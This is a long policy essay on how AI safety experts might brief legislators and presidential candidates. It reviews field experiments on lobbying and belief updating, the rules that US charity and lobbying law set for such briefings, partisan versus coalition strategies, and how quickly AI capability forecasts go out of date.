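A legislator who clicked on the story about Williams may have disagreed with all of it. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and its stories were about wrongful arrests and competition with China, which are easier to picture than loss of human control over AI. Still, the experiment suggests that an expert loses nothing by opening with one person's experience instead of a fact sheet.

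Candidates are harder to study than legislators, but *Which information do politicians pay attention to?* describes an experiment on them. About four weeks before an election, researchers emailed party candidates and offered each a specially written report on climate change or public schools. They varied which aspect of the problem the email highlighted and recorded who clicked on the link. This method works in an election with hundreds of candidates, but a presidential race has far fewer.

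### Who gets the meeting

The best evidence on access is about money. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In each of 191 House districts, about a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns agreed to meet with their representative's office. CREDO randomly chose which offices to tell about the donations and which to tell only that constituents wanted to meet.

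When the offices knew about the donations, senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times more often. Everyone on the guest lists was a donor, so the difference must come from what the offices knew. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that some offices may have taken the mention of donations as a sign that the group cared more about the bill, but a group without donors can't send that signal either.

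The experiment supports the common complaint that AI companies and their investors get better meetings than academics do. All 191 representatives belonged to one party and had not yet cosponsored the bill, so the results may differ for firm allies. The results also don't show that senior officials are easier to convince than junior ones. An academic who meets only a junior aide has less access, but may still reach the person who writes the memo.

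### How officials weigh evidence

Suppose the official reads the evidence. The next question is how far it changes his or her beliefs. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, start from the standard Bayesian rule for learning from a study:

> new belief = old belief + k × (study's result − old belief)

The weight k, which lies between 0 and 1, is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the study's variance, so a more precise study gets more weight. For example, an official might expect a training scheme to raise incomes by 4 per cent, give or take 2, and then read a study that finds 10 per cent, give or take 4. Here k is 4 ÷ (4 + 16), or 0.2, and the official should now expect 5.2 per cent. If the study had found 10 per cent, give or take 1, k would be 0.8 and the official should expect 8.8 per cent.

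Vivalt and Coville tested how people depart from Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs, surveying people at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Of 526 eligible attendees, 162 completed the survey, and the researchers also recruited others at the two banks' headquarters. Participants estimated how likely various results were, saw new evidence, and then estimated again. They changed their estimates more when the news was better than expected than when it was worse, and paid too little attention to how precise the evidence was. They ended up overconfident, with a range of likely effects 31 per cent narrower than Bayes' rule would give.

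The policymakers in the sample were mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, the sort of people who brief ministers. They knew less about the programmes than the researchers did, but began with higher expectations and were more confident in them. Participants gave somewhat more weight to precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of an equivalent confidence interval.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment in Brazil, with slightly more encouraging results. The 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own towns, and could then use lottery tickets to buy the results of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw the results moved their estimates roughly a third of the way from their original guess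 towards the study's finding, though about a quarter did not change theirs at all.

The Brazilian officials did not react more strongly to good news than to bad, but they, too, gave too little weight to precision. A study from Colombia had nearly 11 times as many participants as one from Jamaica, yet officials gave it only about 1.8 times as much weight relative to their prior opinion.

These findings are hard to apply to AI. The officials were judging whether a programme works, so the experiments didn't test whether people resist warnings of disaster. A briefer on AI risk also has no large trial to cite for the chance of catastrophe, and an audience that ignores how precise an estimate is may treat a chief executive's guess much like a measured rate. If anything, the briefer risks a politician believing an uncertain estimate too firmly and feeling misled when it changes.

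There is little published research on what politicians think about AI. According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which uses surveys from 2022 and 2023, only one earlier study had asked American policymakers about AI. That study surveyed 690 local officials and concentrated on uses such as self-driving cars and robotic surgery. Surveys of city and county officials from before the 2026 hacking incidents are a poor guide to what a senator running for president thinks now.

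More surveys cover the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey from an event at Harvard, which included a question repeating the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. In a national poll in July 2023, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with that statement, but only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did in a survey the next year. Because starting points differ so much, a politician's agreement after a briefing is hard to interpret unless somebody asked the same question beforehand.

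### Cosponsors and votes

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) tested private, one-on-one briefings of the kind AI safety groups give. Zelizer worked as an intern for the Veterans Caucus in an unnamed American state legislature. His study covered 76 legislators and 16 bills on veterans' affairs, or 1,216 legislator-bill pairs. He randomly chose four bills for each legislator and set out to explain them in person, with a one-page report on the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost. All 76 agreed to a meeting, and he briefed 74 face to face.

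He then counted cosponsors, a form of public statement. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills they had discussed with him (41 of 304) and 8.1 per cent of those they had not (74 of 912). The difference of 5.4 percentage points has a standard error of 2.2, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. The 76 meetings produced about 16 additional cosponsorships.

The increase came mainly from legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. The briefing made almost no difference among those least inclined to support the sponsor. Zelizer warns that information can therefore widen the gap between supporters and opponents.

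Information could also reduce support. One bill contained a drafting error serious enough to anger powerful lobbyists, and Zelizer pointed out the error to the legislators he briefed. They were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill than their colleagues, 93 per cent of whom voted for it. This is weak evidence because it concerns a single bill and Zelizer noticed the case only afterwards, but it suggests that the briefings did more than remind legislators to add their signatures.

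Zelizer combined these data with those from a second experiment a year later and found that legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed were also more likely to cosponsor the bill. This indirect effect was nearly 80 per cent as large as the effect of a briefing. García Martínez's habit of asking for introductions therefore makes sense, since one convinced member may influence others.

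In a separate experiment, a bipartisan caucus of new legislators discussed randomly chosen bills. Discussing a bill raised support for it most among legislators from the party opposing its sponsor. Legislators normally seem to support a bill less simply because the other party proposed it, and the bipartisan discussion nearly eliminated this effect. Experts who want to persuade opponents may therefore do better by getting a group from both parties to discuss a proposal than by meeting each opponent alone.

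The messenger matters too. *Limits of Lobbying* describes four more experiments in two states between 2016 and 2018, in which a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate citizen advocate or professional lobbyists did. Zelizer worked inside the legislature, whereas ControlAI and the AI companies are outsiders with something to ask for, so his results probably overstate how much influence they can expect.

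Constituents' opinions are a different kind of information, one that appeals to a politician's interest in re-election. Butler and Nickerson (*Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*) surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008. They sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion. Coppock (*Information Spillovers*, 2015) reanalysed the data to allow for legislators sharing the results with colleagues, and concluded that the total effect was about twice the original estimate.

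But *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) found in another field experiment that most state legislators do not care about learning public opinion. The results fit together if politicians ignore polls on most days but notice them when they must vote soon on something their voters have a view about. If so, a good local poll would be most useful to AI experts just before a vote. Because such a poll measures voters' opinions more than the danger itself, a politician who acts on it may change course when those opinions shift.

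### Brazil's new mayors

Few experiments have measured whether a government adopts a policy. For their other experiment, Hjort and colleagues went to a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in October and November 2016. The mayors would begin four-year terms in January, so their position resembled that of a president-elect. They also had considerable power to act on their own.

The researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. An experienced local presenter explained what such letters say and how much they had raised tax payments in earlier trials, took questions, and handed out a printed summary. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the towns to ask whether they were sending reminders.

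In the comparison group, 31.7 per cent of towns were using them. Attending the session raised the chance by 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3). The plausible range runs from roughly zero to 21 points, so the result is encouraging but imprecise. This estimate is for the mayors who attended. Averaged over everyone invited, the effect is about 4 points, or one additional town for every 25 or so invitations.

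The mayors' tax officials also held more accurate beliefs about the letters long afterwards, which suggests the mayors passed on what they had learned. Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked equally well.

The policy was very easy to adopt because reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and have few opponents. A law that lets officials block a profitable AI model is much harder to pass and more expensive to enforce, and well-funded companies will oppose it. The nearest equivalent in a presidential transition would be a small step the president can take alone, such as telling one named official to collect reports of serious AI incidents.

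### Helping people who already agree

Zelizer's finding about like-minded legislators fits a theory that the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff published in 2006. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* argues that much lobbying is free labour for legislators, though people usually think of it as persuasion or as an exchange of money for votes. A legislator cares about several issues and has too little staff time to work on them all. The lobbyist supplies facts, draft text and political intelligence on one issue, which lets the legislator get more done on it.

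Suppose a senator already wants rules for AI but also works on rural hospitals, and his aides have 20 hours a week for both. If drafting an AI amendment takes ten hours and an outside group can do eight of them, the senator can introduce the amendment and take only two hours from hospitals. The group's help lets him do more about AI without changing his views.

The theory explains why lobbyists spend so much time with allies, which would be wasteful if their job were to change minds. It also predicts that briefing a firm opponent achieves very little, because he has no use for help with a goal he opposes and may only learn which arguments to prepare for. On this view, an AI safety group should offer Ro Khanna's office help with legal drafting and spend little time on a senator who considers the subject a hoax.

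But the theory takes politicians' goals as given, and many politicians are still deciding what they want on AI, as the Democrats' evasive replies to Axios about Sanders's call suggest. A briefing might therefore change their position as well as their workload. Zelizer's finding also fits persuasion better than subsidy, because legislators who learned of the error in a colleague's bill withdrew their support.

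The chance to persuade undecided politicians may be shrinking. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) uses a survey and case study to trace how early AI policymaking in the American states, which had seemed bipartisan, became polarised. As politicians take sides, more of experts' useful work will probably consist of helping allies, and persuading opponents will probably take the kind of mixed discussion that Zelizer studied.

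### How often do politicians keep a promise?

Governments keep their promises more often than their reputation suggests, which matters if a candidate promises to act on AI. The largest comparison, *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017) by Robert Thomson and colleagues, covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that entered government were much more likely to see their pledges fulfilled than parties that did not. Parties that governed alone had the highest rates, with or without a majority in the legislature. In coalitions, a party's pledges were more likely to be fulfilled when it led the government or when a partner had made a similar pledge.

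A US president heads a single-party administration, which should make promises easier to keep. Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office, as he had promised, and he needed nobody's consent. But Labour governs Britain alone with a large majority and has still not passed the AI law it promised in 2024. The average fulfilment rate covers thousands of pledges, many of them easy to keep and most chosen by the parties themselves. A pledge that an outside expert persuaded a candidate to make probably has less support in the party and a lower chance of being kept.

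The candidate also has to win. Suppose an expert secures a promise from someone with a one-in-ten chance of becoming president, presidents keep 60 per cent of such promises, and a third of the promises kept would have become policy anyway. The promise then has a 4 per cent chance of changing policy (0.1 × 0.6 × ⅔). The same promise from a nominee with an even chance of winning would have a 20 per cent chance. These figures are invented, but they show why early promises from many candidates can be worth less than they seem, and why it makes sense to seek them only if they are much easier to get.

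### What carries over to a presidential campaign

The Brazilian result is the most relevant to a transition, because new executives with real power learned about a policy shortly before taking office and some adopted it. The evidence on donors probably applies to campaigns too, since they need money at least as much as House offices do. Zelizer's results give some reason to expect that a briefing will influence sympathetic candidates more than hostile ones.

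The first obstacle to going further is the small number of candidates. Even if researchers could choose six of 12 candidates at random to brief, and none of the other six adopted the proposal, at least five of the briefed six would have to adopt it for the result to pass the usual statistical test. The test also assumes that candidates don't influence one another, but they copy popular positions and avoid unpopular ones within days.

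Campaigns are also secretive. Hjort and colleagues reached someone by telephone in 81 per cent of the towns in their study, but no campaign will tell a researcher which advisers changed the candidate's mind. A campaign may announce a position months after a briefing, and the speechwriter may not know where the idea came from.

Success stories are hard to interpret because politicians choose whether to attend briefings. In Brazil, younger and college-educated mayors were more likely to attend. An AI safety group similarly meets the politicians who are curious enough to accept, and they might have moved towards its position without the meeting.

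Perhaps the biggest difference between these experiments and AI briefings is that AI briefers have rivals. The state where Zelizer worked had 579 registered lobbyists, but none represented veterans. The legislature also had no veterans' committee, so his report may have been the only careful account of a bill that most members saw. A candidate who hears about AI from a safety researcher may hear from OpenAI and a union within days. None of these experiments shows how much of a briefing's effect lasts after politicians hear from rival briefers.

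### An experiment that safety groups could run

AI safety groups could learn much more from the briefings they already give by randomizing when each office is briefed. A group would first find offices that have agreed to a meeting, either in Congress or in the state legislatures, whose roughly 7,300 members allow a much larger sample than a presidential race. It would then pair offices with the same party, similar committees and similar records on AI, and toss a coin to decide which office in each pair is briefed now and which is briefed three months later. Every office would eventually be briefed, so the only loss would be the delay.

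Before the first meeting, the group should publish which outcome will be measured. A good choice would be whether the member cosponsors any bill on a fixed list, or writes to a federal agency about AI safety, within those three months. Both leave a public record, so researchers don't have to rely on polite answers. A university with no part in the briefings should measure the outcome. It could also survey aides about their beliefs and record how many hours they spend on AI, which would help distinguish persuasion from subsidy.

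The number of offices depends on the size of the effect. Let *p* be the share of offices that act without a briefing and *q* the share that act with one. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each group needs roughly

> 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*q* − *p*)²

offices. Four cases give the following totals.

| Acting without a briefing | Acting with a briefing | Offices needed |
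| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 35% | 48 |
| 20% | 40% | 158 |
| 20% | 30% | 582 |
| 8.1% | 13.5% | 1,030 |

The last row uses Zelizer's figures, and its total is nearly twice the number of voting members of Congress. He needed only 76 legislators because he compared how each one treated bills that had been explained to them and bills that hadn't. An AI group could do the same by tracking ten bills in each of about 100 offices and explaining five, chosen at random, to each office. But AI bills overlap more than bills about veterans do, and an aide who learns why one proposal requires incident reports will understand the next proposal better too. The comparison would then understate the effect, because the briefings would also influence how offices treat the unexplained bills.

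A doubling from 20 to 40 per cent is a more practical target. ControlAI alone had met staff from more than 90 congressional offices by May 2026, so two or three groups together could probably find 158 that nobody had yet briefed, especially if they included state legislators. They should allow for cancellations, because if a fifth of the offices assigned a briefing cancelled, the share of them acting would drop from 40 to 36 per cent and the total number of offices needed would rise to about 240. They should also draw lots only after offices have agreed to meet. If they randomised invitations instead and only 38 per cent accepted, as in Brazil, they would need about seven times as many offices.

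Aides talk to each other, so offices still waiting for a briefing could learn its content from offices that have had one, which could hide a real effect. The group can reduce this by putting the offices of close colleagues in one cluster and tossing one coin per cluster, though the experiment would then need more offices. A major AI incident during the three months would ruin a simple before-and-after count, but it would do less harm to the experiment because both groups would hear about it.

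Such an experiment would add little to the cost of the briefings. Persuading an advocacy group to risk publishing a disappointing result would be harder, since donors like to hear that meetings work. A funder could solve this by paying for the evaluation in advance and promising not to cut the group's budget over the result.

For presidential candidates, the best substitute is a dated forecast. Before each meeting, the briefer would write down the candidate's published position, the exact request, and the chance that the candidate would adopt it within six months without a briefing. An outside forecaster would also estimate this chance for every candidate, including those the group never meets, and a university would keep all these records sealed until after the election. If the forecasts were about right for unbriefed candidates but much too low for briefed ones, the briefings would be a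 plausible explanation, though with so few candidates the difference could still be luck.

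## May experts take a party's side, and should they?

An expert who wants to help only one candidate has to consider the law as well as the politics. In the United States, what the law permits depends mainly on who pays the expert.

### What the law allows

Many American think tanks and research groups are charities, which pay no income tax and whose donors can deduct their gifts. In return, they must stay out of election campaigns. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) treats this ban as absolute. According to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, the ban covers indirect help as well as donations and endorsements, and a charity that breaks it can lose its tax exemption and owe special taxes. In a letter to the political parties, the IRS (2008) explained that charities may still talk to candidates, and that their leaders may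 support a candidate as private individuals, though not in the charity's publications or at its events.

The IRS has issued no guidance on how a charity should brief a candidate, so lawyers have worked out rules from its guidance on related subjects. Under the rules listed in Bolder Advocacy's *Nonpartisan Candidate Education*, a charity may urge all the candidates to adopt a position and may offer them all the same material. If there are too many candidates to reach, a charity may narrow the list by reasonable, objective criteria, according to Alliance for Justice's *501(c)(3) Contact with Parties and Candidates concerning Election Protection Efforts* (2018). A place in the televised debates would probably be an acceptable criterion.

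A charity may not ask candidates to pledge support for its policy, because the IRS could conclude that it favours those who agree. ControlAI asks British politicians to sign a statement. An American AI safety charity that did the same with presidential candidates would risk its tax exemption.

Social welfare organisations also pay no income tax, but their donors get no deduction. According to Alliance for Justice's *Candidate Education*, these organisations may do some partisan work as long as it isn't their main activity. A super PAC can't lend a campaign its policy staff, because it may not coordinate its spending with candidates.

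Individuals have the most freedom. The Federal Election Commission's *Volunteer activity* gives the example of a lawyer who writes policy papers for a campaign without pay from anyone, which is not a contribution. If someone other than the campaign pays for the lawyer's time, the campaign has received an in-kind contribution, meaning goods or services instead of money. Corporations, including incorporated non-profits, may not contribute to federal candidates. A social welfare organisation may therefore endorse a candidate publicly but can break the law by lending the campaign a salaried researcher. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, makes an exception for employees who make up the hours.

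Foreign citizens who work on AI in the United States may volunteer too. They can attend a campaign's strategy meetings but must not take part in its decisions. If a British group paid an employee to write for an American campaign, the group would be making an illegal foreign contribution.

A meeting with a candidate counts as lobbying under federal law only if the candidate already holds certain federal posts. The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) lists the president, the vice president, White House staff, senior and political appointees, and members of Congress and their staff. Candidates and transition teams are not on the list. A conversation about an AI bill with Vice President JD Vance or Senator Jon Ossoff can count as lobbying, but the same conversation with Pete Buttigieg or Governor Josh Shapiro does not. Shapiro's state, Pennsylvania, may have its own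 rules.

An employee becomes a lobbyist by making more than one such contact and spending at least 20 per cent of their working time on lobbying over three months. For someone who works 40 hours a week, this is about 104 hours a quarter, including time spent preparing papers for the meetings. The employer then has 45 days to register, unless it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying that quarter. An expert who briefs a campaign's aides throughout 2028 may never reach these limits. But if the candidate wins, some of those aides will join the White House on 20 January 2029, and conversations with them will start to count.

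In England and Wales, the Charity Commission lets charities campaign for a policy that a party also supports, but not for the party or its candidates. Charities that deal with politicians must stress their independence and balance their involvement with the parties.

The American rules have changed little for AI groups since the start of 2025, despite attempts to loosen them. The Trump administration joined two churches in asking a federal court in Texas to stop the IRS from enforcing the campaign ban against the churches. The court dismissed the case in March 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026). The churches appealed, and in September the Justice Department told the appeals court that it largely agreed with them, as Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech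 case* (2026) reported. The IRS also plans new guidance, but only for religious organisations, so an AI charity should assume the full ban still applies to it.

On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. Super PACs and politically active non-profits still may not coordinate with candidates, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Political-Party Coordinated Expenditure Limits*. A party can now presumably pay for as much policy work as its nominee wants, so an expert who has chosen a side could take a job with the party.

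### When one campaign asks a charity for help

Suppose a candidate's policy director calls an AI safety charity in February 2028. She wants a briefing, the charity's research on AI agents that hack other companies, a five-page plan for her candidate and some lines for Thursday's debate.

The charity can accept the meeting, but it should then offer one to the other presidential candidates, including those in the other party. It can also send the research if it is public and the charity would give it to anyone who asked. But it should refuse to write the debate lines or the plan. Publishing the plan afterwards might not solve the problem, because Bolder Advocacy advises charities not to produce new research at a candidate's request. If the charity was already working on a paper about hacking agents, it could finish the paper and release it to everyone at once.

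The policy director might instead send her own draft and ask for comments. The rules do not clearly cover such a request. Correcting a false statement about how AI models work is much like answering a question from a member of the public. Rewriting her section on enforcement is closer to working for the campaign, and a cautious charity would decline.

One of the charity's researchers could still write the plan as a volunteer, if the idea is her own and she does the work in her free time. Election law lets employees make incidental use of their employer's office for such volunteering, up to an hour a week or four hours a month. Tax law is stricter for charities. If someone uses a charity's assets to make an endorsement, the IRS treats it as campaigning by the charity. So she should use her own laptop, and the campaign should not present her as the charity's representative.

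If the charity broke the rules and spent $20,000 of staff time on the plan, it would owe $2,000 at the rates in a 2002 IRS training text. If it then failed to correct the violation, it would owe another $20,000. A manager who knowingly approved the work could owe $500. Losing its tax exemption would cost the charity far more, but the IRS has rarely imposed that penalty. In its 2008 letter, the IRS said it had examined fewer than half of the allegations it had received since 2004. It found violations at more than two-thirds of the organisations it examined, but mostly just warned them. From 2010 to 2017 it investigated 205 organisations, or about 26 a year. A charity that publicly opposes the sitting president's AI policy might not want to rely on such leniency.

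These restrictions ease after election day. A president-elect is no longer a candidate, so the charity can write a memo for the transition team without taking sides in an election. If it wants to help the planning teams before the vote, it should make the same offer to both nominees.

### Working inside one party

The best argument for joining one side is that presidents mostly hire and listen to people from their own party. The Vulcans and most of Project 2025's authors had longstanding ties to the presidents who later employed them. Campaigns also show unfinished plans to people they trust, so an insider can object to a bad paragraph on AI before the candidate defends it in public. An expert who is equally friendly with both campaigns may first read it in the press.

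The disadvantage of taking a side is that the other party may win, either this time or next. In a made-up example, each party has an even chance of winning. An insider has a 30 per cent chance of getting a proposal adopted if her party wins and none if it loses, so her overall chance is 15 per cent. An expert who advises both parties has a 10 per cent chance whoever wins. But if the other party also has an even chance of winning the following election, and would repeal the insider's policy because it looks partisan, the chance that her policy is adopted and survives that election is only 7.5 per cent. The other expert's chance stays at 10 per cent if neither party has a reason to repeal the policy.

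Partisan work makes most sense for measures that must take effect quickly, such as an emergency order after an AI incident. An inspection system that takes years to build needs support from people who may now be in opposition. Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order shows the danger of relying on one president.

Experts who take sides may also make AI a more partisan issue. During the 2026 midterm campaign, politicians had not yet divided neatly by party over AI. In *From Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, US political figures sound alarms*, Wagner and Vigdor describe the Senate race in Michigan, where both nominees wanted action. The Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, proposed turning AI companies into public trusts overseen by elected regulators. The Republican, Mike Rogers, asked the companies to slow down and said a national security framework for AI would be a "top priority". House Speaker Mike Johnson,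 also a Republican, wanted guardrails but feared that hasty action would help China.

Ossoff told a rally that Trump "dismantles precautions and calls us fools for worrying". This is ordinary campaign language for a Democratic senator. If AI researchers say the same, a Republican who shares their concern will find it harder to agree with them publicly.

### Briefing both parties separately

An expert who briefs the parties separately can ask each to support the whole proposal, not just the parts both would accept. The expert can also give each politician the reasons most likely to matter to them. In Michigan, an expert could have talked to Rogers about foreign spies stealing AI models and to El-Sayed about the power of a few companies. The expert could then have asked both to support a duty to report serious AI incidents, without either candidate having to be seen agreeing with his opponent.

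This approach also fits charity law most easily. Richard Neustadt managed it for decades, though his advice on organising a presidency was less divisive than a call to regulate an industry.

An expert who gives each side different reasons may start giving them different facts. It would be dishonest to tell Republicans that Chinese models are the main danger and tell Democrats that American companies are. A good safeguard is to write each memo assuming the other party will read it. Separate briefings also take more work, since an expert needs trusted contacts in both parties. A small group may have a close relationship with one campaign and only exchange polite emails with the other.

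### Building a coalition

A cross-party coalition can reassure politicians that supporting a proposal will not look like joining the other side. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, which neither party usually has. But people who disagree about almost everything else may agree on little about AI beyond their concern about it.

The Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute hosted in Washington on 15 September 2026, brought together an unusually wide range of people. The speakers included Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser. The programme also included two members of Congress from Texas, the conservative Republican Chip Roy and the progressive Democrat Greg Casar. Brumfiel reports in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* that Sanders and Bannon both talked about AI going rogue, with Sanders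 warning that it could escape human control and Bannon attacking the arrogance of the people building it.

The institute's themes for the day included keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power and holding someone responsible for what AI systems do. Almost anyone could support these goals without agreeing on whether to pause development, create a regulator or make companies liable for harm. Neither Brumfiel nor Wagner and Vigdor report that the speakers agreed on a bill. Before the event, Sanders's spokesperson made clear that he and Bannon would not share a stage. The event showed that politicians from both ends of the spectrum fear losing control of AI. That is useful to a candidate who worries about seeming eccentric, but the event gave that candidate no policy to adopt.

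In a letter that month, more than two dozen organisations made a much more specific request, that the White House publish its voluntary framework for reviewing powerful AI models before their release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The framework resulted from an order Trump signed in June. His administration showed it to a few technology companies in August but did not publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led the effort. The other signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and Free Press on the left.

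These groups agreed that the public should know how the government reviews frontier models, that Congress should be involved and that secrecy could entrench the biggest AI companies. They could make their request without agreeing on whether reviews should be compulsory or whether officials should be able to block a model. The free-market groups would probably oppose a strict licensing system that Public Citizen might welcome. But each group had its own reason to want the framework published, since it needed to see the rules before it could criticize them as too weak or too strong.

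Conservatives have formed their own coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future, which launched in March 2026 and includes the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies, the Family Policy Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. It planned to spend at least $10 million that year on lobbying and advertising, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*. Its members want "common-sense" guardrails and oppose giving AI companies legal immunity or removing state protections, a position many Democrats share.

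The alliance's launch material focuses on families, creators and workers. It doesn't define the guardrails or propose tests for catastrophic risk, though its video raises the question of whether people will control AI or AI will control them. The alliance is useful to a safety expert mainly because Republican politicians already know and trust many of its members. An expert could ask it to support a rule on dangerous models as well, but would have to explain what the rule does for families and couldn't assume that members share a concern about superintelligence.

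The White House letter is the best model for cross-party work on AI because it asked for one thing that each signatory could want for its own reasons. Incident reports and regular briefings for Congress could attract similar support. A ban on superintelligence is harder to negotiate because its supporters must agree on both the danger and the remedy.

Most AI safety groups would probably do best to brief the parties separately and form coalitions around narrow requests. Individual experts who want to work for a party can volunteer or take a job with it. Ideally, each party would have some of these experts, so that neither had to rely on advice from people it regards as opponents.

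### What an endorsement cost *Nature*

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023) reports Floyd Zhang's experiment on how the endorsement affected trust. In the summer of 2021, Zhang randomly assigned 4,260 Americans to read about either the endorsement or the journal's new visual design. Participants then rated their trust in *Nature* and in scientists generally, and could ask to see *Nature* articles about COVID-19 vaccines.

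Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those in the other group, and far fewer of them asked for its articles. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly, and most of the increases were too small to distinguish from chance. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate. *Nature* therefore seems to have lost trust among the people it most needed to reach about vaccines, without helping Biden. Its editors responded that they would still endorse candidates when necessary. They might reasonably think that a journal has a duty to speak even if it loses readers.

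The experiment applies most directly to AI experts who publicly endorse a candidate, for example by signing an open letter as scientists. The drop in trust in scientists generally is especially concerning because one group's endorsement could make it harder for uninvolved researchers to be heard.

Zhang's finding applies less well to private advice. Voters can't lose trust in an expert over a memo they never hear about. Zhang also studied members of the public, whereas a senator's staff may be used to getting information from people who vote for the other party. Private advice can become public, though, when a campaign boasts about its advisers or someone leaks a document. The public might then react as it did to *Nature*, or more strongly because the expert seemed to be hiding something. An expert could reduce this risk by telling each campaign from the start that the others have received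 the same offer.

### The objection to private advice

Even an expert who treats both parties equally can have influence that voters never see. Voters can reject a candidate's AI plan, but they can't question the people who shaped it without knowing who they are. Nobody elected these experts, and they may be most influential when a politician knows least about AI and is least able to notice a mistake. They also influence which problems politicians pay attention to. A candidate who spends an hour hearing about loss of human control can't spend that hour with office workers who expect AI to replace them. Federal lobbying law doesn't list candidates and transition teams among the officials it covers, so anyone can brief them repeatedly without the meetings counting as lobbying.

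Experts can answer that the politician still makes the decision. That is true, but less reassuring when the politician has heard only one account of the facts. They can also argue that AI companies will brief candidates anyway. This is a good reason for independent experts to brief them too, but not for keeping their advice secret. A better defence of privacy is that politicians speak more freely in private. The aim should be to keep that benefit while letting the public judge the advice.

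It would help if expert groups published the names of their funders, the campaigns they offered to brief, those that accepted and what they asked them to do. Some campaigns might refuse a meeting on these terms, and a charity must not publicise one in a way that suggests support for the candidate. Releasing the full list after election day would reduce both problems, but voters would learn about the meetings too late to take them into account. In Britain, government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but shadow ministers have no duty to disclose theirs, so voters there may not learn about those meetings before an election either.

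Publishing the advice itself does more, because critics can check it. If a group gives a candidate a misleading statistic, a rival expert can correct it before it appears in a speech. Heritage published its Project 2025 book early, which was awkward for Trump but let voters see what his allies wanted to do. The groups that asked the White House to publish its AI framework would struggle to justify keeping their own proposals to a future president secret. Experts can still keep their conversations with a candidate private, as long as they publish their written advice.

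Offering every candidate the same access prevents an expert from secretly favouring one of them. It doesn't help people whom no candidate invites, such as workers or researchers who think the risk is exaggerated. Candidates are responsible for hearing from these people, though experts can suggest whom to invite.

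## How do short and fragmented timelines change the work?

An expert who starts briefing presidential candidates in December 2026 is preparing for a government that takes office in January 2029. The election will happen on schedule, but AI companies release models whenever they are ready, and nobody knows what those models will be able to do by the inauguration.

The candidates also have limited power in the meantime. Donald Trump can veto bills until he leaves office. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. States and other countries write their own AI laws. A candidate who accepts an expert's argument may be unable to act on it for two years, while other people make the decisions that can't wait.

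### How quickly a memo goes out of date

METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates, including those in the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), put the recent doubling time at about four months.

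Suppose an expert writes in mid-December 2026 that the best models can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, or two working days. The inauguration is a little over 25 months away. If the length of these tasks doubles every four months, it will double about 6.3 times by then and grow roughly eightyfold, to about 32 working weeks of 40 hours each. If it doubles every seven months, it will double about 3.6 times and grow about twelvefold, to about five working weeks.

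| Date | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-December 2026 | 2 days | 2 days |
| First Democratic primary, 22 January 2028 | 4 weeks | 1½ weeks |
| Election, 7 November 2028 | 21 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Inauguration, 20 January 2029 | 32 weeks | 5 weeks |

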